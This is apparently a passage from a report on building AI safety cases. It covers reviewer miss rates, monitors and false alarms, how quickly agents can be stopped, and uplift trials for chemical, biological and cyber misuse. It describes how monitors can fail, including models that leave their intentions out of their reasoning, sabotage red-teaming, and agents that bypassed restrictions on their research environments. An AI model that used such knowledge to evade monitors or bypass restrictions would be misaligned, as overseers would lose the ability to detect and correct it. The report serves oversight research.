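But nobody checks the other 190. Suppose 95 per cent of harmful actions are among the ten requests that still need approval, and the programmer's miss rate on those falls from 60 to 10 per cent. The overall miss rate is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 14.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the chain cannot use the 10 per cent figure. The result also depends on whether the actions were sorted correctly into risky and safe ones, and the module would need evidence that they were.

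A developer can easily record how often users approve an agent's requests and how often they interrupt it, but neither figure measures how often they miss a harmful action. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100 per cent. Interruption rates are just as ambiguous, because a user who stops interrupting the agent may have good reason to trust it or may have stopped watching.

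In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days. The chain would have to test its reviewers on whole tasks, which takes far longer. If reading the record of one task takes half an hour, reading 299 records takes about 150 hours.

### How many planted faults a claim needs

Under the standard test for a miss rate, a team that plants 299 faults and sees reviewers catch them all can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If reviewers missed 1 per cent of faults, the chance that they would catch all 299 would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. If reviewers miss one, the team needs 473 planted faults in total to make the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 628.

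The team has to choose the number of planted faults in advance. If it plants 299 and extends the trial to 473 whenever it sees one miss, its chance of passing reviewers whose true miss rate is 1 per cent rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Even reviewers who miss only 1 fault in 200, half the permitted rate, would catch all 299 only 22 per cent of the time. A team that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either much better reviewers or a larger trial that allows some misses.

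Reviewers also have to read the items that contain no planted fault, which adds to the time the trial takes. If 1 item in 100 contains a planted fault, they have to read 29,900 items to see 299 of these faults. Thirty people reading 50 items a day would need about 20 working days. Planting faults in a larger share of items would shorten the trial, but reviewers who keep finding faults will look harder than they do in ordinary work.

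The result would also be an average across the thirty reviewers. Each would see about ten faults, and a reviewer who misses one fault in ten on average would still catch all ten about 35 per cent of the time. The chain therefore could not use the trial to identify its weakest reviewer or to claim anything about one person on a night shift.

The planted faults must resemble the agent's own, including the way the agent presents them. Agents usually write a summary of their work, and a misleading summary can draw a reviewer's attention away from the fault. A trial without misleading summaries may greatly understate how often reviewers would miss faults in the work of a model that is trying to deceive them.

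A developer can produce realistic faults by telling an agent to sabotage the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a developer directs an AI system to subvert the developer's research and checks whether the oversight it uses in practice catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues read the proposal as concentrating on automated oversight. A developer could also give the sabotaged work to human reviewers, and the share they failed to catch would be the miss rate the module needs. No frontier developer appears to have published this rate for its staff.

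### When two reviewers make the same mistake

If one reviewer cannot get the share of missed faults down to 1 per cent, a company may add a second. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent. In practice they rarely are, because the second reviewer may see that a colleague has already approved the change, and both may rely on the same summary from the agent.

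THERP, a method for estimating human error that engineers developed for nuclear power stations, has formulas for the chance that a second reviewer misses a fault the first has missed. If each reviewer's miss rate is N, that chance is (1 + 6N)/7 under moderate dependence and (1 + N)/2 under high dependence. When N is 10 per cent, these come to about 23 and 55 per cent. Multiplying by the first reviewer's 10 per cent gives joint miss rates of about 2.3 and 5.5 per cent.

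| | Each reviewer misses 10% | Each reviewer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate dependence | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High dependence | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Second always repeats the first's mistake | 10% | 1% |

Dependence between reviewers raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when each reviewer misses less. If two reviewers each have a 10 per cent miss rate, high dependence makes their joint miss rate 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent. If each has a 1 per cent miss rate, the factor is about 50. A safety case that multiplies several small miss rates therefore deserves particular suspicion.

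The fractions in THERP come from expert judgement about people in control rooms, not from measurements of people reviewing AI agents. They help show how much could go wrong but are a poor substitute for a trial. The chain does not need them if a trial shows both reviewers the same planted faults, in the order and with the information they would have at work, and counts the faults that both miss. If 299 faults produce no joint misses, the pair's miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the dependence between the reviewers.

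### What happens to code review as output grows

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from software companies. A programmer there typically submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before the company merges it into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

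By April 2026, output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
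| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

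Merge and revert rates stayed flat. A revert undoes a change after somebody has found a problem with it, so these figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weak evidence about the miss rate, because a fault that nobody notices never leads to a revert. He et al. acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The number of harmful changes also matters to a safety case, and it can rise while their share stays the same. By the end of the study, AI use had raised reverts per developer to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level.

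Reviewers at this company do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. After the goal was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to receive a human review. Scrutiny appears to have declined because reviewers had more code overall to review, although the company's labelling may have favoured safer changes.

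Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from coding agents merged faster on average than human ones, but that four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. It suggests that the agents' changes may be narrower in scope. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and contributors who did not own the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents.

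These findings can all be true, since a large pull request may attract more comments than a small one and still receive fewer per line. Comments are also a poor measure of human attention, because bots wrote about half of them at He and colleagues' company. None of these studies used planted faults, so none can supply a miss rate. The company's records do provide a defeater for any miss rate measured earlier. If the chain had tested its reviewers before their workload doubled, the result would no longer support a claim about them.

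### Why most alerts are false

A monitor lets a few people supervise many agents by showing them only suspicious activity. How useful this is depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it raises 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 1 alert in 112 is real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours to review.

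Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about 1 alert in 12 real and reduce the work to about 180 hours. But a monitor that raises fewer false alarms usually catches fewer harmful actions too. If its catch rate fell to 70 per cent, it would miss 30 harmful actions in a million instead of 10.

The people who review alerts also miss some of the harmful actions that the monitor flags. An engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 111 times out of 112, so she would see little evidence from day to day that this was a bad habit. If she dismisses 20 per cent of real alerts, she and the monitor together miss 28 per cent of harmful actions, which is the 10 per cent that the monitor never flags plus a fifth of the 90 per cent that it does.

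The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether several frontier models would sabotage safety research, and a language model flagged some runs as sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that researchers checked a subset of the flagged runs by hand and found that all of them were false positives. Sabotage was rare in these tests, if it occurred at all, so occasional errors by the grader could account for every flagged run they checked.

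OpenAI's early monitoring of its internal coding agents produced few alerts for people to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps, over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, raised moderate-severity alerts that went to staff, and none raised an alert at the highest level. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would have produced at least 200,000 alerts.

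A low number of alerts is good for the people who read them, but it does not show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is useful evidence, but it covers only behaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest level would support a claim that serious misbehaviour was rare only if OpenAI also showed how often the monitor catches planted examples of it.

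### How quickly people can stop an agent

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026 after its agents bypassed restrictions on their research environments. Automated checks screen the activity, AI investigators examine what the checks flag, and people receive the most serious cases. According to NDTV Profit, high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. In one case in September, a person began reviewing the evidence three minutes after the system flagged it.

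Those figures are not upper bounds. "Typically" leaves out the slowest cases, which matter most to a safety case, and one three-minute response does not show how long others took. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reported in October 2026 that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for everything. Only frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. Paging for most other activity is limited to office hours, and it is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

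Response times can grow from minutes to days when staff work only office hours. If alerts arise evenly through the week and staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, an alert waits about 15 hours on average before anyone is at work. One raised on Friday evening waits up to 64 hours. An average response time calculated only from alerts that paged someone would not show these delays.

Stopping an agent involves several delays. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, Help Net Security reported, and reviewers then have 30 minutes to show that it is false. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to OpenAI's description of its Control Room system, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported in November. If each step took the full time allowed, stopping the agent would take just over an hour, and the technical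 shutdown would account for about 1 per cent of it.

Even then, cutting off the model's output would not undo the agent's actions or necessarily stop a program it had already started. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take about 360 in that hour. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a customer's medical records, the chain needs approval beforehand, however fast the response is.

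Operators have to make their own claim about alerts. For external use of its most capable models, OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the system supports it, OpenAI can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. The pharmacy chain could not rely on OpenAI's response times and would have to show that its own staff receive the alerts and act on them at night and at weekends, when pharmacies are often still open.

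### What developers report about their own staff

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, which bear on how well employees can review that research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work. It defines "led" as completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

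Anthropic also reports on its ability to oversee its agents and intervene, and OpenAI reports how often agents need human help with tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues consider the rate of intervention the closest measure to staff understanding, but it falls both when agents improve and when people stop checking their work. Neither company has proposed a threshold for these figures at which it would limit its use of AI. Anthropic has warned that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

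Anthropic also writes reports on the risk that its models will sabotage its work. METR has reviewed the 2025 pilot report and the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The external team that examined Google DeepMind's case describes its contact with the developer as limited compared with METR's. Close contact helps a reviewer check claims about staff, because an outsider cannot observe how employees review code. Where a risk report relies on employees to notice sabotage, an outside reviewer should ask how many attempts were planted to test them, how many they caught, and how busy they were at the time. If the developer does not have these figures, the report should not count employee review as a safeguard.

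### What remains if automated review replaces people

The trend at He and colleagues' company suggests that claims about human reviewers may be temporary. Automated review there already covers more pull requests than human review does. Bodkin and colleagues quote a post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". At that stage, nobody approves individual actions and few people read finished work.

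There is a good safety argument for the change. An automated reviewer does not tire, and a company can test it again whenever the model changes. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, a reviewer must catch all of 2,995 planted faults. A machine can do that test in an afternoon, but it is unrealistic to ask it of people. If the automated reviewer passes the test and human reviewers cannot, a safety case should rely on the automated one.

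The main weakness is that the checks can fail together. An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both come from the same developer. OpenAI describes several layers of protection that reduce its reliance on any one of them, but also says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a model learns to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, every layer that relies on that reasoning becomes weaker at once. Planted faults can reveal this weakness only if they include sabotage by a model that conceals what it is doing.

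Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping a claim that people understand the work. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it without letting them consult an AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design, what the implementation does and the process that produced it, and be familiar with its main results. They need not explain the model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole understands. If they fail, they must stop developing the work, and anything that depends on it, until they have corrected the failure. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release.

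If auditors chose 59 pieces of work at random and every team passed its comprehension audit, a developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that people understand more than 95 per cent of the work. But comprehension audits are still a proposal, and no study has measured whether teams that pass them catch more faults. Someone can explain a change correctly and still overlook an error in it. Understanding is stronger evidence that people could repair a system, or recognise that its automated reviewers have failed, than that they miss few faults.

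Answering alerts is the job that automation is least likely to remove. Even if the monitor could stop the agent without asking anybody, somebody would have to decide whether to restart it. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would be stopped by mistake about ten times a day. Restarting an agent after a real alert has the same effect as dismissing the alert.

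Automatic stopping does make the human claim easier to support. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. With a pause of this kind, an engineer who is asleep costs the company time, and the module no longer needs to prove that she responds quickly once the pause is in force. It still needs to prove that she does not wave real alerts through. For the pharmacy's agent, the claim might be:

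*Every critical alert pauses the agent at once, and it stays paused until an engineer has examined the evidence. Engineers handle no more than 20 alerts a day and restart the agent after at most 5 per cent of real alerts.*

Testing the 5 per cent figure takes 59 planted alerts with no wrong restarts. This is feasible, but the chain would have to mix the planted alerts with ordinary false ones in realistic proportions. At 1 real alert in 112, it would need more than 6,000 false alerts, which would take one engineer over 300 days to review at 20 a day. The claim would also matter more as monitors improved. If a monitor caught 99 per cent of harmful actions and engineers wrongly restarted the agent after 5 per cent of real alerts, about 6 per cent of harmful actions would get through, and wrong restarts would account for five-sixths of them.

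## Claims about uplift to malicious users

The customers, programmers and engineers in the claims so far all want the system to work properly. Someone who opens a free account to get help making a poison does not. The developer can argue that its safeguards would stop him, or that the model would add so little to what he could already do that stopping him hardly matters. To argue that the model adds little, it needs a claim of this form:

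*The model gives people of skill level S no more than U uplift towards harm H.*

Here S describes people's training, money and time, and H is a harm specific enough to test, such as making a certain class of poison. U is the most uplift the developer is prepared to claim. U needs a baseline, because a model may help much more than an internet search but no more than a rival model that anyone can download.

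Google DeepMind's case on scheming used an argument of the same kind, that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm. If the uplift claim holds for a model with its safeguards removed, the developer does not have to prove that refusals, filters or account bans work. It still has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable, which depends on this sum:

added successes = people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

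The developer does this sum for each skill level, and relies on safeguards for any group where it cannot support a low enough U.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers report uplift in two main ways:

absolute uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

relative uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 novices could make a particular poison using the internet alone and 3 in 10,000 could with the model. Their relative uplift is 3 and their absolute uplift is 0.02 percentage points. If 10 in 100 trained chemists could make it without the model and 15 in 100 with it, their relative uplift is only 1.5, but their absolute uplift is 5 percentage points, 250 times that of the novices. A limit of 2 on relative uplift would be exceeded for the novices but not for the chemists.

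Relative uplift cannot exceed 2 if half the control group succeeds, and it is undefined if nobody in that group does. A module should therefore report the success rates of both groups, so that readers can calculate absolute or relative uplift.

Uplift can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find.

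### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives one group of people the model, withholds it from a similar group and compares what the two groups achieve. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

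To measure uplift, researchers start by recruiting people whose skills match those of the malicious user in the claim. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They then gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, so that unfamiliarity with chatbots would not hide the models' effect, and randomly chose which participants could use the models. Volunteers can have the same skills as a malicious user, but they are probably not as determined.

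The control group sets the baseline. Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Developers' own rules use older baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those available in 2023. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with a much more recent baseline. It compared novices using Beam, an open-weight model, with novices using another open model. The trial covered only planning, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

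Comparing a model with its rivals shows what one release adds, but it can miss a steady rise in the success rate across releases. If each of four successive models has 1.3 times the success rate of the one before, each increase is well below a limit of 2, but the final rate is almost 2.9 times the original.

Next, researchers decide whether to give participants a model with its safeguards on. An inability argument requires a model without them, often called a "helpful-only" model. If the safeguards stay on, a low result may mean only that participants did not find a way around them, so the result belongs in an argument about safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, but such models can still refuse because of their training.

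Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so an uplift study has to use a harmless proxy task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) proposes five criteria for choosing one. In order of importance, the task should be safe even when it goes wrong, hard enough that few or no people complete it without AI, similar to what the imagined attacker would do, divisible into stages that people can attempt separately, and scorable without an observer's opinion.

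Finally, whoever scores the results should not know which group each participant was in. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two couriers who took no part in scoring collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before assessment. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, so their expectations could still affect how hard they tried.

### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

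Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a proxy. Participants got goals rather than instructions, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

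The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

People with the models did better on most of the smaller measures. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. In the tasks after the first, a larger share of the group with models completed each monitored step, except for one of the 22. The exception was the final step of the DNA assembly task, where the models often gave wrong answers.

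Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think that the models helped less, while those without access came to think that the models would have helped more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### What nine successes can rule out

The main result rests on the nine participants who succeeded. The ratio of the success rates is 4/77 divided by 5/76, or 0.79. The usual approximation gives the logarithm of this ratio a standard error of √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65, and hence a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used another method and reported 0.24 to 2.62. Both intervals include no effect and a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The estimated absolute change is a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 6.

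A developer therefore could not cite the trial to claim that these models at most double novices' success. "No significant difference" means that the researchers did not detect an effect, but the module requires the upper end of the interval to be below U. At U = 3, the claim would narrowly pass, but only for mid-2025 models, these volunteers and these tasks.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the group using the models to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they found, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If the models had no effect and 6 per cent of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 510 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling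 of the odds. At 156 hours per person, the two groups would spend roughly 160,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with 24,000 for the planned trial.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimate leans towards a benefit because the model uses data from the tasks where more people succeeded. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

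The ratio for a whole chain of tasks can also differ from the ratio for one task. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, which suggests no such compounding, but the range is 0.69 to 2.35. Since H is usually the end of a long chain, a module that uses the typical-task figure as its U would need to justify applying it to the whole chain.

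### Description instead of statistical power

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that larger trials are the answer. In their pilot study, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a final result at least this favourable to ChatGPT half the time.

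They conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. Researchers should instead record what happens at each stage, where people get stuck and how they use the AI. For example, an early version of the study used a model that accepted video and audio, and it often told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

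A description can show how long a trial's result is likely to last, but it cannot replace the trial in an inability argument because it does not supply U. If novices failed because the model invented buttons or recommended the wrong materials, a better model could remove the obstacle, and the measured uplift would be weak evidence about the next release. If they failed because they lacked dexterity, the result might hold for longer. Hong and colleagues' record of 22 steps shows that one study can collect both kinds of evidence.

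### Biology tasks on a computer

Trials that need no laboratory have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without language models to just over 17 per cent with access to several, an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 3.4.

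Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. It is always further from 1 than the relative uplift, which is the ratio of success rates, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. If success rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the odds ratio would be 4 and the relative uplift 1.6. A module that mixes the two measures could overstate uplift or set a limit whose meaning is unclear.

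Novices with models outscored human experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a long virology task, however, novices with models scored lower than novices without them (0.534 versus 0.582). The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, so the models had less to add. Uplift would probably have looked larger if participants had had to find the paper themselves.

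Novices with models did much better than novices without them, but the models alone often did better still. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the average score was 0.605 for models alone and 0.422 for novices with models. The participants evidently did not get the best out of the models, so someone who relied on them more, or used them better, could have gained more uplift than these novices did in 2025.

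*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, infers from the two large trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That fits the data, but the trials also differed in participants, scoring and task length. In the module, each result supports a claim about a different H. Getting good answers to questions is one step towards making a biological agent, and the laboratory trial shows that later steps remain difficult for novices.

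### How trials have affected developers' thresholds

Anthropic has published more about its uplift trials than any other frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial. In that trial, two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans using a detailed rubric.

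That trial informed the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. It applied ASL-3 because it could no longer confidently rule out this kind of uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift found in Anthropic's trials contributed to the decision. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg (2025), who quote this description in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question how well such evaluations measure the danger from amateurs. For a safety case, it matters most that Anthropic added safeguards once it could not support the claim of low uplift, without waiting for proof of high uplift.

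For the next level, ASL-4, Anthropic asks whether a model could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 by asking people with PhD-level expertise to write a complete plan for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would be an important signal if the average score was more than twice the control group's or if the average plan had fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

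The table shows the results for three models. The scores without the model and the absolute uplift follow from Anthropic's published scores and ratios.

| Model | Score with the model | Score without it | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

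Claude Opus 4.5's estimated uplift was 1.97, just below the registered signal of 2. If the group using the model had scored 0.678 instead of 0.668, the estimate would have reached 2. Anthropic compared its best estimate with the threshold, but an estimate that close to 2 could support an upper bound of U = 2 only in an extremely large trial.

Relative and absolute uplift also show different trends. The ratio rose quickly from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then only slightly to Opus 4.5, which suggests that progress slowed, but the absolute gain rose by about the same amount each time. Part of the difference arises because the control group had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, up from two in the Opus 4 trial, and scored higher as a result. A threshold expressed as a ratio is harder to reach when all participants have more time.

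Average scores can also hide changes in the chance of a plan that works. Anthropic considers its thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, the chance of a plan with none would be about 1 in 76,000 at the Opus 4 failure rate and 1 in 1,100 at the Opus 4.5 rate. Real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, and the second group had more time, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show that the chance of a flawless plan could rise almost seventyfold while the ratio of average scores rises only modestly.

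Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. Its evidence included the trial, computer-based biology tasks, and attempts by outside experts to obtain dangerous help. Under Anthropic's rules, a result below a "rule-out" threshold can establish that a model lacks an ability. A result above the threshold shows only that the test can no longer rule out the ability, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge the evidence as a whole.

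OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its tiers for chemical and biological risk by uplift but gives no trial results. In the lowest tier, a model adds little to public information or gives experts minor help. In the next, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. In the highest, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the work without human intervention. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and it treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound. Both rules suit a safety case, but OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful", so an outsider could not tell whether a relative uplift of 1.4 would count.

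### Attacks the model can carry out itself

The uplift claim fits cyberattacks poorly because a model with the right tools can do much of the work without a skilled user. OpenAI's middle tier for cyber offence covers substantial uplift to small organisations, and its highest includes a model that finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without human intervention. For such a model, S has little effect on the result, and the developer has to make a claim about what the model can do regardless of who instructs it.

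Anthropic assessed the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.5 with automated challenges, in which the model had to break into test systems, rather than with a trial involving people. It concluded that the model did not show catastrophically risky abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again reported results from internal evaluations and said that this model and the related model Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released.

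Automated challenges can support an inability claim if the model fails them by a wide margin under strong testing. They are less informative when the model succeeds, because an attacker still has to choose a target, get the model to cooperate, avoid arrest and profit from the result. Only a study with people could measure how much the model helps with those steps. Such trials are feasible, since Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on uplift studies in cybersecurity as well as biology. The small organisations in OpenAI's middle tier would be the natural participants, since a person's skill and the model's ability both matter at that level.

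### Whether novice trials understate the danger from skilled groups

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard the model's mistakes and use the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that models often outscored the novices using them, which supports this view. On this argument, the results of a trial with undergraduates mainly reflect their limited skill at using the model.

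Skilled groups also start from a higher success rate. In the invented example above, 1,000 novices who tried to make the poison would have 0.2 additional successes because of the model, and ten chemists would have 0.5. It would take 2,500 novices to add as much risk as the ten chemists, so a trial that included only novices would miss most of the added risk.

Experts may get less uplift because they already know much of what the model could tell them and may have colleagues who know the rest. Zhang and colleagues emphasise novices on the grounds that AI increases the number of people who could attempt harm at all. However, a novice trial can overstate uplift to real attackers. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A lone attacker would have to solve those problems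 as well, and the model may help less with them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill holds people back. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard lack of skill as the main barrier for untrained people. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider hands-on knowledge important, though some think its importance is overstated. Anthropic itself remains uncertain. Hong and colleagues' results support both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells using only the internet, although experts had thought that people normally needed a mentor for this, but nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

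The expert trials do not resolve the dispute, because the experts wrote plans while the novices did physical work. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the scores of people with PhD-level expertise, and the laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices. To compare the groups, researchers would have to give both the same task, models and time limits, and no published trial appears to have done so. Until then, a novice trial supports a claim about novices only. The module should either include separate tests of skilled people or assume that the model helps them substantially.

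### What replaces trials for the strongest models

Trials are slow. When Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 in its own trial, and relied on automated tests to argue that the released version performed the same.

Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models give little uplift to people with basic technical backgrounds. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, Anthropic treats several of these models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help such people with known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. The inability argument now applies only to CB-2, the ability to replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need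 to design and use a novel weapon.

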